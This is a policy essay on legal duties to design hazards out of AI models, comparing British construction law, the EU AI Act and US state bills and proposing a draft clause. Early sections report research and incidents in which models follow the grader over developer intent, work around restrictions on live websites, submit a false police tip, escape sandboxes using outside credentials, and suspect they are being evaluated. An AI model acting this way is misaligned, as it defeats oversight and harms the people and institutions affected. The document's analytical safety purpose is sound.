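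In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general habit of doing whatever the grader seems to reward, even if the developer wants something else. This habit is hard to detect because it looks the same as doing what the developer wants whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

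| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 other coding tests, the models also tended to follow the grader more as training continued, though the strength of the trend varied. OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have weakened the tendency. But nobody had designed the tendency, and it grew stronger during training meant to make the model more capable.

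Safety tests are also less reliable if a model is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty. A high score is then weak evidence of what the model will do when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues point out that punishing bad behaviour in training may only teach the model what graders reward in that setting.

### Why unwanted traits spread

A trait can spread during training even if it does nothing to earn a reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a very simple program to choose better actions. They gave some actions a trait that had no effect on the reward but was more common among the good actions. The trait became more common during training. When the researchers made it more common among the bad actions instead, it became rarer.

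The results closely followed the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. A simplified version is:

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait and the reward ÷ average reward

Covariance measures how far two things vary together. Suppose that half of a model's answers sound confident, and that 60% of the confident answers are correct, compared with 40% of the hesitant ones. The grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.5 and the covariance between confidence and reward is 0.05. If each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its reward, the share of confident answers rises by the covariance divided by the average reward, which is 0.1, taking it from 50% to 60%. Although the grader scores only correctness, after enough training the model may sound confident even when it is wrong.

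*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as doing whatever the grader rewards. In a simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can also make this strategy dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

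That would be awkward for developers, because varied training is also the usual way to correct narrow bad habits. Moving the coin around the level, for example, would stop the program from simply running right. But if the prediction is correct, very varied training could replace many small faults with a general one that is harder to notice. NIOSH's warning that a substitute can bring new dangers seems to apply to such training.

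Under this framework, if developers could measure these pressures early in training, they could change the tasks or the grader before a harmful trait became common. This would be much closer to combating risks at source than testing the finished model is.

Developers make better progress on failures that someone has described precisely enough to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten such failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this also works in larger models, developers will find it harder to argue that reducing a known failure is impracticable. The approach helps less with failures that nobody has described.

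Developers also cannot rely on screening their training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave harmfully.

### What can a developer foresee?

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

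In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

A developer could foresee that a model with live internet access might get around a restriction and affect strangers, even if nobody could reasonably have predicted a false murder tip. The law on foreseeability does not usually require anyone to predict the exact course of an accident. Cutting off the internet removes this hazard from the tests. Anthropic could have done so earlier, though the tests would then have been less realistic and might have missed problems that appear only on real websites.

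These incidents happened during testing and internal use, so a check just before public release would have come too late to prevent them. Regulation 9 avoids a similar gap by also protecting construction workers.

Another weakness of testing is that a language model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a steel beam bends by the same amount whether or not an engineer is measuring it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) warned that this could make safety tests unreliable. By December 2026 the problem had become a practical one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

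This makes good results harder to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately weakened the model's sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That could be a large improvement in safety. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

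Researchers can partly avoid this problem. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach their models about the grader, partly because a model that read the same information in the task might recognise that it was being tested. With this method, someone must still suspect a particular problem and design an experiment to look for it.

A developer can also prepare for hazards that it has not identified. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* that ordinary safety checks catch only what an engineer thought to check for. Their system compares the dangers in each command to a robot with a library of known hazards. If it detects a danger that is not in the library, the robot does not act until a person has added suitable safeguards. The system can still fail to detect a danger.

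The table sorts the main hazards by the strongest step developers can take against each today. Some entries will change as methods improve, and a hazard can move down the table if a deployer gives the model a web browser or a developer publishes the weights.

| Hazard | Strongest step today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions through a tool the model does not need | Remove | The developer or deployer can withhold the tool |
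| Specialist dangerous knowledge, with private weights and no web access | Largely remove | Filtering works in small models and seems to improve with size |
| The same knowledge, with published weights | Reduce | Fine-tuning can restore it cheaply if someone has the data |
| Known failures such as sycophancy | Reduce | Developers can measure them and train against them |
| Exploiting loopholes or pleasing the grader | Reduce | Developers can fix known loopholes, but tests may miss the general habit |
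| Working around restrictions while using a tool the model needs | Reduce | Training helps, but test results may be misleading |
| Hacking by a model that people use for programming | Only control | The dangerous skill is too close to the useful one |
| Harmful behaviour that nobody has anticipated | Only control | Limited permissions and monitoring can contain it, but nobody knows what to remove |

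## What design duties does the law already place on AI developers?

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing in AI law to regulation 9, but it does not apply yet. Developers of the most capable models already have duties in Europe and California, mainly to assess and manage risks and report them to the authorities. A developer can usually comply without removing any particular hazard.

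The EU's data protection law, adopted in 2016, requires organisations to build privacy into their systems "by design and default". Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development*, described the draft AI Act as continuing a trend in European technology law towards regulating design, with requirements for training data, testing, human oversight and risk management.

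### Article 9 beside regulation 9

Article 9 binds providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and test it before sale against thresholds set in advance. The table compares the measures in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the current official text, with those in regulation 9.

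| | Regulation 9, Great Britain | Article 9, European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First | Eliminate foreseeable risks | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development |
| Next | Reduce the risks that remain or, failing that, control them | Where appropriate, mitigate and control risks that cannot be eliminated |
| Then | Inform clients, contractors and other designers | Inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them |
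| Limit | What is reasonably practicable | What is technically feasible |
| Covers | Construction projects of any size | AI systems on the Act's high-risk lists |
| Protects | People who build, maintain, clean or demolish the structure, those who work in it, and passers-by | Anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk |

Article 9's order differs from Regulation 9's mainly in putting elimination and reduction in the same step. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and marks them down for career gaps, which hurts people who have been ill. The company could stop the tool from reading employment dates, which would remove the hazard, or adjust it so that gaps count for less. Regulation 9's order would require the company to try removing the hazard first. Article 9 could be read as allowing either option. The stricter reading, that the company must also try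 removal first under Article 9, is more convincing, because the next step is only for risks that "cannot be eliminated", and a provider that could have eliminated a risk has not reduced it as far as is feasible.

"Technically feasible" also sounds stricter than "reasonably practicable", since it does not mention cost. A parapet is technically feasible, so the architect in the earlier example would have to build one whether it cost £20,000 or £200,000. But another paragraph limits the whole article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. That word probably makes cost relevant, though it doesn't specify how much is too much. No court has ruled on this, because the duty is not yet in force.

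While drafting the Act, lawmakers argued about how far providers should have to reduce risks. The Commission's original proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared that wording with amendments from the Council and the European Parliament, and preferred the Parliament's version because it allowed for reasonableness. The final text is a compromise that uses "as far as possible" and reasonableness in different paragraphs.

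Unlike regulation 9, Article 9 requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, be "judged to be acceptable". An architect who has done everything reasonably practicable can go ahead with a roof that is still fairly dangerous, but a provider cannot sell a system that remains unacceptably risky. However, the article does not define what is acceptable, and for most systems the provider makes that judgment without an outside assessor.

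The drafting is also unclear about misuse. Providers must evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse, but the paragraph that requires them to adopt safety measures refers only to risks from using the system as intended. Because paragraph 5 refers to all the risks identified and evaluated earlier, a court would probably conclude that providers must address the risks from misuse too.

### Which systems, and from when

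The Act has two lists of high-risk systems. The first covers sensitive uses, such as biometrics, education, employment, policing and access to essential services. The second covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, if the AI has a safety function and the product needs a third-party assessment. A bank's system for answering customers' questions would generally be on neither list, but a system that decided which customers could borrow would be on the first.

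Article 9 was due to apply to the first list from August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Machinery has left the second list, as an earlier section explained. The dates were moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce them were late, according to the European Union's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The EU was not prepared to apply this duty without standards, which the Robens committee had also relied on to make a broad duty workable.

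Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that has sold one copy of its applicant-ranking tool by then can keep selling the same version indefinitely. This spares companies from redoing finished work, but it also discourages them from improving it, because a company that rebuilt its tool to make it fairer would have to meet the full requirements. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

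The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Regulation 9, by contrast, applies from the first sketch. Article 9 of the Act does call for providers to manage risk during development, but if a company abandons a dangerous system before launch, the Act may never have applied to that system.

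### Who can remove the hazard?

The company with the duty under Article 9 often cannot remove the hazard. Suppose the applicant-ranking tool runs on another developer's language model. The company that sells the tool is the provider of the high-risk system. It can limit what the tool reads, fine-tune the model if the developer allows it, or choose a different model, but it cannot filter the text the model learned from or change what the model's original training rewarded.

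The law deals with this mainly by requiring the provider and the model's developer to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will supply.

A similar problem arises when a customer turns a general AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. The original company must cooperate by handing over documentation, describing the system's known limitations and giving access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with a line in its terms of use. Australia's model safety law is much stricter with powerful designers, because their duties depend on what they can actually control.

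The Robens committee said a similar gap in the law on machine designers was unfair. The AI Act does better than that law because it has separate rules for developers of powerful models, but those rules do not include Article 9's order of measures.

### A ban that works as a design duty

The Act's most specific design requirement is a prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans marketing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans marketing systems whose design or training makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless those systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

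The second part of the ban applies to ordinary image generators. Unlike Article 9, it does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. It also covers open-source systems, which are free to use and modify, even though the Act exempts them from many of its other rules, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The law's preamble suggests safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting who can use it. It does not rank them, and it states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A developer may therefore leave the hazard in the model if it controls the hazard with safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

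While lawmakers were negotiating, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, argued that careful providers should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. It was particularly worried about open-source developers, who cannot control what happens after release. The final text partly meets this objection, because it applies only where a system can produce the images without "significant technical modification". However, providers are still expected to anticipate simpler ways of getting past their safeguards.

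It is unclear whether fine-tuning counts as significant. It changes the model itself, which suggests that it does, but it can also be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues used it to reverse a safety filter in a protein model for about $80. If regulators treat cheap fine-tuning as insignificant, anyone who publishes the weights of an image model will have a strong reason to clean the training data. If they treat it as significant, developers might be able to comply with a safeguard that a hobbyist can remove in an afternoon.

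### Article 55 and the most capable models

The AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that a system is high-risk because of how people will use it, whereas a model has "systemic risk" because of its capabilities. That risk can appear during training, before anybody has decided what the model is for. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

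These duties do fall on the company that makes the design decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the provision, shows four of them, which have applied since August 2025:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, "including their sources";
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its equipment against theft and intrusion.

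Article 55's reference to the sources of risk resembles the European principle of combating risks at source, but the article does not require a developer to eliminate risks, reduce them as far as feasible or rank its measures. A developer that leaves dangerous knowledge in its model but blocks dangerous questions has mitigated the risk.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that gives more detail. A developer can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55, and a developer that does not follow the code must show that it complies in some other adequate way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code, which Meta refused to sign.

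The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the part of the code that applies to these models. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must:

1. identify the systemic risks, always including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
2. estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, using tests of the model and other evidence;
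3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for mistakes in the tests and for safeguards that fail;
4. if they are not acceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Under this commitment, the developer may not continue development, use the model inside the company or release it publicly until the risks are acceptable. This is stricter than anything in regulation 9, which never requires an architect to abandon a building. But developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They have to justify these to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, so the criteria can't be completely arbitrary.

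The code gives eight examples of safeguards. Filtering the training data comes first and limiting access to vetted users comes later, but nothing in the code makes this an order of preference. If a model could help someone make a virus more infectious, and a classifier brings that risk below the developer's own limit, the developer need not consider whether it could have cheaply removed the dangerous knowledge from the model. By contrast, an architect who could put air-conditioning units in an empty yard cannot leave them on the roof merely because few technicians fall.

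The code could require something close to elimination when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities. Safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the developer intends to release the model. A classifier on the developer's servers can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights, and fine-tuning can easily undo refusal training. Filtering the training data may therefore be the only listed safeguard with much chance of being adequate. The developer could also decide not to publish the weights.

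The experts who led the drafting of this chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that they expected hundreds of models to pass the computing threshold within a few years. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Building Safety Regulator's experience suggests they were right to worry about staffing.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, gain access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November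 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The power to order risk reduction would let the AI Office insist on a design change that neither Article 55 nor the code specifically requires. So far the office prefers discussion, and the European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

### California and New York

American lawmakers have twice considered a general duty to keep AI models from being unreasonably dangerous, and it did not survive either time.

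California's legislature passed the first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. It required one specific feature, the ability to shut the model down completely, but did not rank safety measures. Many of the duties would have begun before training, when a developer can still change what goes into the model.

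Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security. These are reasonable criticisms of the bill's scope, but they do not show that a duty of reasonable care is a bad idea, and they could equally support extending that duty to more models.

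A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate and protect their models from theft. With each new model they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, including before public release.

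SB 53 influences design mainly by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. It does not specify what any of the safeguards must be. If a developer promises in its framework to filter virology out of the training data, leaving it in could break the law. But the developer chooses what to promise, and can change the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise promising as little as possible, although customers and journalists can read the framework and compare it with those of competitors.

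New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and banned them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording based on SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban on deploying such models.

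| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Take care to prevent unreasonable risks | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Build in a specific safety feature | Full shutdown | None | None |

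Publication may still change some designs. A company that has to describe its safeguards in public may be embarrassed to have none, and regulators will learn what good practice looks like, which they would need to know before enforcing a stricter duty. But the CDM Regulations give reason for caution, because principal designers were much better at collecting and passing on information than at the activities that might change a design.

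### From factories to social networks

Britain has already tried to apply the 1974 Act's approach to software. From 2018 Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed a proposal for the Carnegie UK Trust to give social media companies a statutory duty of care. They compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park. They argued that the company running it should take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm there, because the company decides how people can meet, what they see first and how easily they can complain.

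Advocates of an online duty admired the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* because Parliament did not have to rewrite its general duties each time industry adopted a new machine. They hoped an online duty would last in the same way and focus attention on how a service works rather than on individual posts.

The UK government adopted the idea of a duty of care in a 2019 white paper, but by the time the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, the single duty had become many separate ones for different kinds of service and content. According to the Act's opening section, these duties are meant to make services "safe by design". Companies must assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate measures in design or operation to reduce that risk. Services that children are likely to use have further duties.

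How much this demands depends largely on codes of practice written by Ofcom, the communications regulator. A company that adopts the relevant measures in a code is treated as having complied with the duty. If a company's risk assessment finds that its feature for suggesting new friends helps abusers contact children, but the code has no measure that deals with this, the company could leave the feature unchanged and still have a strong defence. Woods, Perrin and others argue that this arrangement turns a duty to make a service safe into a checklist.

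They have a good point, and workplace law shows that a code need not have this effect. In *Baker*, two companies that understood the danger of noise below the official limit were liable even though they had followed the code. The Online Safety Act gives companies more certainty than workplace law does, but it also weakens their reason to act on what they know. But Ofcom must be able to defend each measure in its codes as proportionate, and a vaguer duty could have led nervous companies to delete a lot of lawful speech.

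The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children's safety in July. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but its first fines were far smaller. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information. Over the next two months it fined the operator of a "nudification" site £50,000 and a pornography company £1 million for inadequate age checks.

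The failures in these cases were easy to see, because a company had not replied or a site had not checked ages properly. Ofcom did not have to prove that a company should have designed a feature, such as a recommendation algorithm, differently. Prosecutors under the CDM Regulations have also concentrated on breaches that an inspector can see. The comparison is not entirely fair to Ofcom, since most regulators start with simple cases and these fines came within nine months of the first duties.

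The Act covers only some AI products. A chatbot is covered if, for example, users can share its output with one another on the service, or if it searches several websites. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time may not be covered. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. The next month the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

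### AI at work

In early 2026 the New South Wales parliament amended the state's workplace safety law to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that this does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the system causes excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets, unreasonable surveillance or discrimination. Union officials who suspect a breach also gain a right to inspect the system under certain conditions.

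For example, a warehouse might use software that tells each worker which item to fetch next and shortens the time allowed whenever somebody beats the target. Under the new law, the warehouse would have a duty to notice that people are hurting their backs and to change the settings. The company that wrote the software would not have this duty, even though it may have made the shrinking target impossible to switch off. The state's version of the Australian model law does place a duty on designers, but it covers plant, substances and structures. "Plant" includes tools and equipment, and it is uncertain whether a program on its own would count.

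An EU country could pass a similar law, because the AI Act lets member states give workers more protection when employers use AI. But this permission only covers employers' use of AI, so it would be a weak basis for a national duty on model developers.

In Great Britain, the nearest existing duty is in section 6 of the 1974 Act, which covers articles for use at work. It most easily covers AI inside a machine. For example, a program that steers a warehouse robot probably falls within section 6 as a component of plant, unless a more specific product law applies.

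The law is much harder to apply to a language model that an office worker reaches through a website, because the model would have to count as "machinery, equipment or appliance", words that Parliament chose in 1974 with physical objects in mind. In a 1996 dispute between St Albans council and the computer company ICL, a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program counts as goods but that the program itself does not. His remark concerned sales law and was not necessary to the decision, so a criminal court could take another view of safety law. But the judges in *Paul Wurth* refused to stretch the meaning of "prepares", so a prosecutor could not count on a broad reading of these words either.

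There are also practical obstacles. The developers of most leading models are abroad. Section 6 covers foreign machines by placing a duty on the importer, but it is not clear that anyone imports a model that runs on a server in another country. A general chatbot also has no single intended use at work, although the Act does cover plant that people use outside work as well.

If a court did apply section 6 to a model, the developer would take on the section's research duty and, if prosecuted, the reversed burden of proof. Suppose a maintenance engineer asks an AI assistant how to isolate a machine from its power supply, follows a wrong answer and is electrocuted. The danger of confident mistakes is well known, so the developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. It would have to show that it could not practicably have prevented the mistake or made the assistant refuse to answer.

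Section 6 would still miss many of the hazards that worry AI researchers most. It covers articles that are unsafe when someone at work uses or maintains them. If a criminal at home used the same assistant to plan an attack, the section's main duty would not cover the victims.

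## How could a hazard-elimination duty for AI developers be written?

A legislator could adapt regulation 9 to AI models in less than a page, but some of its terms would have to change. The clause below is an illustration, and no legislature has considered it.

> **Duties of AI model designers (illustration)**
>
> 1. A designer is anyone who, in the course of a business, trains or modifies an AI model, chooses the tools it can use or approves its release, or has someone under their control do so. Each designer is responsible for what they can control.
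> 2. A designer must eliminate, so far as is reasonably practicable, foreseeable hazards that the model creates for anyone's life or health, including through misuse.
> 3. If eliminating a hazard is not reasonably practicable, the designer must, so far as is reasonably practicable, reduce the risk through the design and then control the remaining risk.
> 4. These duties begin when the designer starts to plan the model or a change to it. When deciding what is reasonably practicable, a designer may not count a cost that earlier action would have avoided.
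> 5. When deciding whether a measure is reasonably practicable, a designer may count the benefits users would lose, unless another practicable design would preserve them.
> 6. A designer must give those who modify or deploy the model the information they need to manage the remaining risk, and must update that information when they learn of a new hazard.
> 7. Before the main training run starts, the company that controls it must appoint one person, with authority over the design, to coordinate these duties. Other designers must cooperate with that person.

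The clause fixes a few faults in the original. The duty to reduce a risk starts exactly where elimination stops being reasonably practicable, which closes the small gap in regulation 9. The clause mentions approval because the defendant in *R v Paul Wurth SA* escaped conviction after approving a defective drawing that another firm had prepared. The duty to update information comes from section 6 of the 1974 Act.

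Suppose a company (the trainer) trains a general language model that has advanced knowledge of biology. A second company fine-tunes it on scientific papers so that it answers research questions better. A third puts the fine-tuned model into an assistant with a web browser and sells it to the public. The assistant could help someone make a virus more infectious. Each company has made a different design decision, and the second or third could undo the trainer's precautions.

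### A building or a machine?

A developer that trains an AI assistant knows very little about the people who will use it, whereas an architect usually knows the client, the site and roughly what people will do in the building. The developer is more like the manufacturer of a machine that strangers will use in places the manufacturer has never seen, with any design mistake repeated in every copy.

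A duty on AI developers that copied British construction law too closely would exempt whoever trained a general model. *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* cover the designer of a product only if the product is "intended for a particular structure", so the maker of a catalogue window has no duty under them. A general model is likewise not intended for any particular assistant. The duty would instead fall on two companies that had no influence over the original training data.

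Machinery law avoids this. It is written for manufacturers who will never meet their users, and it requires them to consider predictable misuse. But it is also written for machines with a specific purpose. The manufacturer of a cardboard press can list the ways someone might put a hand in it, whereas nobody can list everything that people will ask a general model to do. Companies also keep changing models after release, much as owners alter buildings, and construction law deals better than machinery law with several designers who each change part of the same thing.

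Machinery law is the better precedent for deciding who has the duty and how much misuse they must consider, which are the two most important choices. Construction law is a better guide to when the duty should start and how designers should coordinate. Construction law would also fit well if a model's trainer built a special version for a single vetted laboratory, because the trainer would then know its client.

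### Who is the designer?

Under the clause, all three companies are designers, each for its own decisions. EU law is more selective. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The law firm Freshfields adds that if the company cannot find out or estimate the original computation, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 calculations.

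Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a modifier's duties cover only its modification, and that the original developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model. Both rules are sensible, but the computing test is a poor guide to hazards. Experiments with small models suggest that fine-tuning can restore filtered-out biology knowledge for less than $100. The second company could put dangerous virology back into the model and stay far below the threshold. Because the test is only indicative, a regulator could still decide that the change was significant, but a small company below the threshold would probably assume it was exempt.

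There are so many modifiers that the Commission had a reason to exclude most of them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three approaches: regulating the companies that modify models, requiring the original developers to guard against risky modifications, or relying on guidance and ordinary liability law. They expect duties on the original developers to be necessary, and would add duties on modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Small firms may lack the access they need to test a model properly. If every modifier had to write a safety case, there might not be enough experts to write the safety cases or regulators to review them.

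These are good reasons to spare modifiers paperwork, but weaker reasons to exempt them from the basic duty. British construction law applies to a builder who chooses the size of the joists, but requires little of him when the risks are routine. Likewise, a company that fine-tunes a model to write better legal English would have almost nothing to do under the clause, while one that added virology knowledge would have to justify it.

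Williams and colleagues also warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company is not allowed to use. The words "under their control" are meant to prevent this.

If the trainer publishes the weights, it can no longer vet the people who modify the model or monitor what they do. Many of them will be hobbyists, whom the clause excludes just as construction law excludes homeowners who sketch their own kitchens. The trainer may argue that it could not have foreseen their changes. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) thinks this argument is stronger when third parties have retrained a model and it behaves substantially differently. The argument would be weak for virology knowledge, because researchers have already published how cheaply fine-tuning can restore it. The trainer would have to filter its data before publishing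 the weights and, if that left too much risk, consider keeping them private. In deciding whether to publish, it could weigh the danger against the loss to independent researchers.

### Whose safety, and from what?

Regulation 9 does not protect people in their own homes. A similar gap in a duty on AI developers would be much more serious, because most victims of an engineered virus would never have used the assistant. The clause therefore protects everyone, including the trainer's own staff.

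The clause covers fewer kinds of harm than some other proposals. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and the list of risks that Wasil and colleagues suggest includes economic shocks, misinformation and concentration of power. These harms could be very serious, but the clause asks designers to compare the cost of a measure with the risk it removes, and there is no accepted way to make that comparison for a loss of privacy or a biased decision. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that such judgments are political, and that regulators and the people affected should take part in them. Separate laws on discrimination and privacy seem a better place for these judgments than an engineer's cost-benefit calculation.

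The narrower scope would cover a cyberattack that shut down a hospital, but it might not cover one that emptied a million bank accounts. A legislator who found this unacceptable could widen it to include serious damage to property and essential services.

### Training, internal use or release?

Filtering works best before pretraining begins. Suppose that the trainer's main training run costs £100 million and that a filter for dangerous virology would add £1 million. Once the run is over, removing the knowledge reliably may mean training the model again for another £100 million. If the duty started at release, the trainer could truthfully say that removing the hazard was no longer practicable, and would benefit from having ignored the problem until it was expensive to fix. The clause therefore starts at the planning stage and does not let designers rely on costs that earlier action would have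 avoided.

Internal use is another reason for the duty to start early. Kierans and colleagues point out that a company may use its most advanced models internally for long periods, with wider permissions than usual and out of regulators' sight. Someone could also steal a dangerous model before its release. Kierans and colleagues propose auditing and monitoring from the earliest stages of development.

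Nobody knows at the planning stage exactly what a model will be able to do. The clause allows for this because it covers only foreseeable hazards and applies again to every change. If tests halfway through training show that the model is unexpectedly good at virology, the trainer has to reconsider the hazards then. Requiring a coordinator for every small experiment would be excessive, so a legislator could require one only for training runs above a certain size.

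### Which standard should apply?

The table compares four legal standards by what each would require of the trainer.

| Standard | What a court would ask | Must the trainer filter out dangerous virology? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably practicable | Is the cost grossly out of proportion to the risk? | Yes, unless the cost and lost benefits far outweigh the risk |
| Technically feasible | Can the developer do it? | Yes, almost whatever it costs |
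| Reasonable care | What would a careful developer do? | Yes, if the benefit justifies the cost, even if competitors do not filter |
| Professional custom | What do competent developers do? | Only if filtering is established practice |

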